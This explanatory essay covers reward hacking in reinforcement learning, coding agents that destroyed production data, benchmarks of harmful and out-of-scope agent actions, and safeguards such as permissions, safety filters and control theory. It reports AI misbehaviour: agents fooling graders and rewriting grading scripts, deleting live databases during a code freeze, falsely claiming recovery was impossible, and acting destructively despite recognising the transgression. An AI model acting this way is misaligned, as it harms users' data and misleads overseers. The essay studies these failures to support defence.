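Many developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, calls this common practice and says that omitting the penalty caused neither over-optimization nor unstable training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but varies its strength by domain.

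The choice depends on how easily the model can exploit the reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small models on school mathematics and had either a program or another language model grade the answers. Their method, gradient regularization, steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where they expect hacks to lie. The table gives the true accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which started at 37.5 percent.

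| Grader | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty made almost no difference when the program was the grader, but when the language model was the grader, training without a penalty destroyed the trained model's accuracy. In similar runs with a smaller model, Ackermann and colleagues saw it fool the grader with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. They warn that their own method could favour a reward peak that is broad but wrong.

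Automated checks are not necessarily safe either. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which OpenAI's o3-mini, with access to the test files for its coding tasks, learned to rewrite the grading scripts. But a KL penalty can also preserve bad behaviour. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training made hacks rarer than in the starting model. Raising β to 0.3 removed that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent.

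Other changes limit each training update but not the total drift. *Clipping Bottleneck* (2026) describes DAPO, a training method that drops the KL penalty and restricts updates relative to the previous policy. Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. Ackermann and colleagues calculate that ten rounds of this have the same optimal policy as one round with a penalty a tenth as strong. Replacing the reference policy still improved results in most of their summarization tests, and they attribute the improvement to flatter reward peaks. But a safety guarantee based on the original reference policy weakens with every replacement.

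*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage a bad reward can do without correcting the reward. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead restrict the directions in which training can change the model's parameters, using a clean training run as the reference. This restriction delayed reward hacking on mathematics problems.

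*Countdown-Code* recommends that developers remove hacked solutions from the examples they train on before reinforcement learning, if they can identify those solutions reliably. This filtering makes the reference policy safer. If filtering halves how often that policy tampers with tests, it also halves the bound for any quantilizer built on it.

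## Software agents that damage things outside their task

A coding agent is a language model with permission to run commands, edit files and change databases. Most agents in the research on impact penalties moved boxes around small grids, but coding agents work on data that people need. Since 2025, several have destroyed data they had no reason to touch for their task.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze, which bars all changes. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his entire database during the freeze (reprinted in SFist, 2025). Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, put the loss at more than 1,200 records. The app was only a demonstration, according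 to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, but the data were real and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway, so the agent was wrong about how the system could be repaired. It is harder to establish what the agent got wrong before the deletion. Agents often apologise and explain themselves after such incidents, but Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, warns that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. An apology is a plausible reply to an accusation, and it may not describe what led the agent to issue the command.

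The faults in the surrounding system are clearer. Replit used one database for previews, testing and the live app, so a command that would have been harmless on a separate test database could destroy live records. The freeze was an instruction to the agent, and no software enforced it. If the agent did not know that the test database was also the live one, its model of the world's dynamics was incomplete. But it had an instruction that covered the case, so an unstated value does not by itself explain the harm.

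Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of the development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode for discussing changes with the agent without risking live code. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can edit the development database but can only read a copy of the production one. Changes to the development database's structure reach production only when someone publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the person test them on a copy, and waits for approval. If someone removes a whole production database, Replit can restore it within seven days.

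The data in a column are still lost if someone renames the column and doesn't confirm the rename when publishing. The restriction applies to the database that Replit manages, but the documentation warns that an app may be using a different one.

### When the agent's picture is wrong

An incident from September 2026 is a much purer case of unmodeled dynamics. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was repairing software for analysing stock options and had to rebuild a testing environment. The environment contained *junctions*, Windows links that look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. It also damaged the project's version history beyond recovery, and there was no remote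 backup.

An impact penalty would probably not have helped, because the agent's model predicted only the loss of some test files. The parcel robot had the same problem with the loose floorboard. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, July 2026) reports a similar confusion, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.

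Developers can test whether an agent's mistaken belief about its surroundings caused its harmful actions by correcting the belief and running the case again. Anthropic did this after its models acted against real systems during cybersecurity exercises. One model repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it plainer that the internet was real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

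Anthropic's June 2026 system card for the same model (the developer's report on capabilities and safety, published with the model) similarly reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Analysis of the model's internal workings indicates that it is aware these actions are transgressive. This doesn't fit either kind of omission very well, because the model seems to have represented both the action and the objection to it, but neither representation had enough influence to prevent the action.

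### Measuring harm that a task score misses

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures *harmful success*, in which an agent completes a harmless request but does damage along the way. Ordinary coding benchmarks check only whether the task is done, so they would have given full marks to some agents that cause such damage. In one example, a user wants a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines. Running the script twice should not append the same text twice. The agent meets this requirement by emptying the source file after copying it. The merged file is correct, but the user did not ask for this deletion.

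The researchers built the benchmark from 200 ordinary shell-scripting tasks. One language model made a small change to each request and wrote a test for a particular harm, and a second model attempted the task. They kept a task only if the second model passed the task's original test and also caused the harm. The first model had up to five attempts to find such a change. This produced 1,046 candidates, and the researchers selected the best 150. They then tested four stronger agents that had not been used to build the benchmark.

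| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed with the harm | Completed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

The table shows that stronger models often did harm on the same tasks as weaker agents. It doesn't show how often agents do harm in ordinary work, because Chen and colleagues selected these tasks for the harm weaker agents had done on them. People who checked a sample of 25 tasks judged 84 percent of them valid. The tests check for only one harm per task, and only in the computer's final state, so they miss a file permission that an agent loosens and later restores.

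Qu and colleagues' benchmark, OverEager-Bench, instead tests whether an agent acts outside the scope of a request. In a typical scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing rubbish, project files and an old file with the only copy of the production passwords. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. The benchmark has 500 scenarios and uses fixed rules to classify whether the agent exceeded the request in each run. The next table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded the request in four agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to the computer. The last column shows the average over three models.

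| Framework | Out-of-scope runs, Sonnet 4.6 | Tasks completed, three models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 74.8% |

Every row of the middle column uses the same model. OpenHands stops to ask before continuing, and the other three are more permissive. Asking did not lower the completion rate, although the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out. Protection can therefore have almost no downside in this setting, at least if we ignore the time of the person who answers.

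The wording of a test prompt also affects how often an agent acts outside its task. In 76 scenarios, Qu and colleagues compared prompts that stated what the agent was allowed to touch with otherwise identical prompts that did not. Removing the statement raised the out-of-scope rate of one model in Claude Code from 0 to 17.1 percent. In the full benchmark, which also varied other features, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points. Still, a test that states the limits can make an agent look safer than it will be with users who seldom state them.

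### Developers' own tests

Models have improved quickly on their developers' own tests. Anthropic tests whether a model takes destructive actions in a production system. The first three rows below give the rates from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI tests whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when the task is very hard or impossible. Tenten, a guide for developers, reports the figures from OpenAI's test of unintended behaviour while using a computer.

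| Test | Model | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions in production | Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.8% |
| Exceeding the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards | 48% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |
| Unintended computer use | GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-Review | 4.3% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% |
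| | GPT-6 Astra with Auto-Review | 1.8% |

Auto-Review, an automatic check on the agent's actions, removed about four-fifths of the older model's unintended behaviour but only a quarter of the newer model's. Either the mistakes the newer model still makes are harder to recognise, or the check can't reduce unintended behaviour below a certain rate.

A falling failure rate does not guarantee less damage. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* notes that Mythos Preview was both the best-aligned model Anthropic had released and the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong, its methods are harder to follow, and people have less incentive to watch it. If the failure rate falls to a tenth and people give the agent ten times as many production jobs, the number of failures stays the same. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from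 misalignment as low instead of very low. It attributes the change to its August 2026 risk report, in which it expressed less certainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

The simplest protection is to deny the agent permission to do the damage. If the agent in the junction incident had used an account that could not write to the live folders, Windows would have blocked each deletion, regardless of what the agent believed the links were. This restriction does not depend on predicting what a command will do, so it works even when the agent's model is wrong. In control terms, it limits the actuator, so it applies to every controller connected to that actuator.

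Permissions are cruder than a stability margin because they block useful actions along with harmful ones and don't prevent harm inside the permitted area, such as the emptied file in Chen and colleagues' example. Tenten recommends read-only access by default, with separate grants for writing, deleting and deploying, and passwords that expire quickly. It also advises that a person approve each irreversible action after seeing its target and expected effect.

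Making actions reversible protects against a wider range of mistakes, since nobody has to foresee which deletion will be harmful. But the undo mechanism has to survive the mistake. In April 2026 an agent in Cursor, a coding tool, erased the production database of the company PocketOS. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that the deletion took nine seconds. Qu and colleagues add that the backup was on the same storage volume and was lost with the database. Some actions, such as sending an email or publishing a password, cannot be undone.

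Developers can also extend an agent's authority in stages, as the X-29 team did with flight conditions. An agent might start by reading live data, then edit a copy, then edit the live data with approval, and only later work alone. A count of the forbidden actions an agent attempts while they are blocked is the nearest equivalent to a margin measured in flight. Three blocked deletions in 1,000 jobs would alert developers to a problem without any data being lost, and Tenten advises developers to record such blocked attempts. The count covers only actions that somebody thought to forbid, and developers have to repeat it for each new version of the model.

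### A filter that overrides unsafe actions

A *safety filter* sits between a controller and the machine and replaces an action only when that action would make a failure unavoidable. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) shows that many robotics methods share three parts: a fallback policy meant to keep the system safe, a monitor that checks whether the fallback would still work after the proposed action, and a rule for intervening when it would not.

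Suppose a delivery robot rolls towards a shelf at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs v²/(2a), or 1 metre, to stop. The filter checks ten times a second whether the robot can safely continue. When the robot is 1.3 metres away, another tenth of a second at full speed would leave it 1.1 metres away, with enough room to stop, so the filter lets it continue. At the next check, continuing would leave 0.9 metres, which is too little. The filter brakes, and the robot stops 10 centimetres from the shelf.

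In general, the designer defines a function g(x) that is negative in every state x that counts as a failure. The monitor then uses the value

V(x) = max over fallback policies of min over disturbances of [the smallest g along the future path from x],

and passes an action if V is still at least zero in every state the action might lead to. This is worst-case design again, but it applies only to safety and leaves the task alone. The filter doesn't need to know what the robot is trying to do or how its policy works, so it can be wrapped around a neural network that nobody understands.

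The filter needs a model of the machine, and its guarantee depends on how accurate that model is. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking, the filter still brakes at the same place and the robot hits the shelf at 1.3 metres per second. Allowing for wet floors makes the robot brake about a metre earlier on dry floors too. The filter also needs g, a list of failures in mathematical form. A designer can easily include a shelf in g but will leave out a rug that nobody has mentioned.

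For a coding agent, a filter might treat a state as safe if someone can still restore all the live data. It would allow a deletion only if a usable copy exists elsewhere. This filter would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, but only if its data showed that the backup was on the same volume as the database. In the junction incident, a filter could have avoided the agent's mistake by looking up each link's target in Windows, but not by comparing folder names with a list. Engineers can supply this sort of information much more easily than they can model everything an agent might do.

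Filtering is harder in conversations. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue in *Human-AI Safety* that the consequences of an AI system's output depend on how people respond to it over time, so a filter has to account for the whole feedback loop rather than each output by itself. They propose treating the exchange as a game in which the AI system must be able to avoid harm for any plausible behaviour of the person. The model of the plant then has to include a model of people, which they suggest building on what generative models have already learned about human behaviour. The filter would therefore depend on a learned model whose errors nobody has bounded.

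### Failing the task instead of breaking a rule

A fallback policy is often to stop, and developers have begun to write this into the rules for their models. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, THE Journal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. A model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

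OpenAI's test with impossible tasks measures roughly this behaviour, since an agent can succeed only by exceeding the authorised target. The rule is also close to engineering practice. People approved an exception when the X-29 could not meet its specification, whereas an agent that works around a rule exempts itself without that approval.

Such a rule would have applied to Lemkin's code freeze. It applies less clearly to the emptied file, which no rule protected, or to the junctions, where the agent did not know it was touching live data. A written rule also depends on training to influence the model's choices, and the system cards show that training is unreliable in borderline cases, whereas a permission or a filter works even when training has failed.

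### Agents in teams

All the test results above are for single agents, but companies increasingly use several together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) examined why a team of agents can act less safely than one agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored a problem or passed it on to another agent.

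Testing agents one at a time is therefore misleading, as testing controllers one at a time was for Doyle's satellite, though for a different reason. The satellite's two controllers followed the same equations whether an engineer tested one or both, so a calculation that combined them could find the instability. An agent, however, behaves differently when it works with other agents. If it skips a check only then, no calculation from single-agent results will reveal the problem, so developers have to test the team they intend to use.

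The remedies in the study were organisational. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. Evidently the agents needed someone responsible for acting on feedback, rather than more feedback from each other.

### Does alignment need control theory?

Permissions, filters and staged testing borrow particular practices from control engineering, but Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, wants alignment research to use control theory as a whole. He argues that research on making AI systems act as people intend (alignment) consists mostly of observations about particular models and lacks methods that generalise. He also thinks researchers have no shared account of where each safeguard acts or how safeguards interfere with one another. His *Alignment Control Stack* therefore divides an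 AI system into ten layers, from the physical hardware up to society, each with its own measurements and means of control.

To show how two layers might connect, Perrier models training as

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − uₜ + ξₜ, yₜ = c·wₜ + vₜ.

Here w is the list of the model's parameters, u is the training update, and ξ and v are noise. The output y is one measured behaviour, such as a toxicity score, and c is a known list of coefficients relating y to the parameters. An LQG controller can then choose updates that keep y near a target.

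The example assumes that somebody already knows the target parameters, because its cost function penalises the distance between them and w. A single score also gives little information about a model with billions of parameters, since they can change in nearly every direction without changing c·w. Doyle found that LQG, the method used here, has no guaranteed margins, so an error in c could matter a great deal. Perrier does include robust control among his tools, and he responds to the objection that formal methods are infeasible by aiming for high-probability bounds instead of certainty. That aim is reasonable for noise, but a bound on unmodeled dynamics needs a different kind of evidence, as it did for aircraft.

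Another argument for control theory concerns AI systems that keep learning after release or help to build their successors. If small errors in a system's values grow with each round of training, no initial setting is accurate enough. At 5 percent growth per round, an error becomes about 130 times larger after 100 rounds. With feedback, the starting point matters much less. If developers measure the error each round and remove half of it, the error shrinks by 45 percent per round, and they don't need to know the growth rate precisely. They can also pause training while they measure, which avoids the delay that the bather in the shower faces.

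Critics reply that human values have no set-point or error signal, because nobody can write down the target or reliably measure how far a given model is from it. They add that if developers had such a measurement, they could train the model towards the target and would not need control theory. The main objection stands, but the claim about training is too strong, because a model that keeps learning can drift after it reaches the target, and correcting that drift is feedback.

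In the same example, suppose the measurement is off by a constant b, perhaps because the model has learned to look slightly better in tests than it is. The correction removes half of the measured error, and the true error settles at about 1.1 times b, however small it was at the start. A stronger correction brings it closer to b but never below it. Feedback therefore makes the result insensitive to the starting point and the details of training, but gives no protection against errors in the measurement.

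How much control theory can contribute depends on how well the harm can be measured. File deletions can be measured well, and Qu and colleagues do so by comparing the computer's files before and after each run. Developers can therefore set a limit on such damage, check whether it has been exceeded and correct for it. They have no comparable way to measure whether a model's advice leaves people better off over several years.
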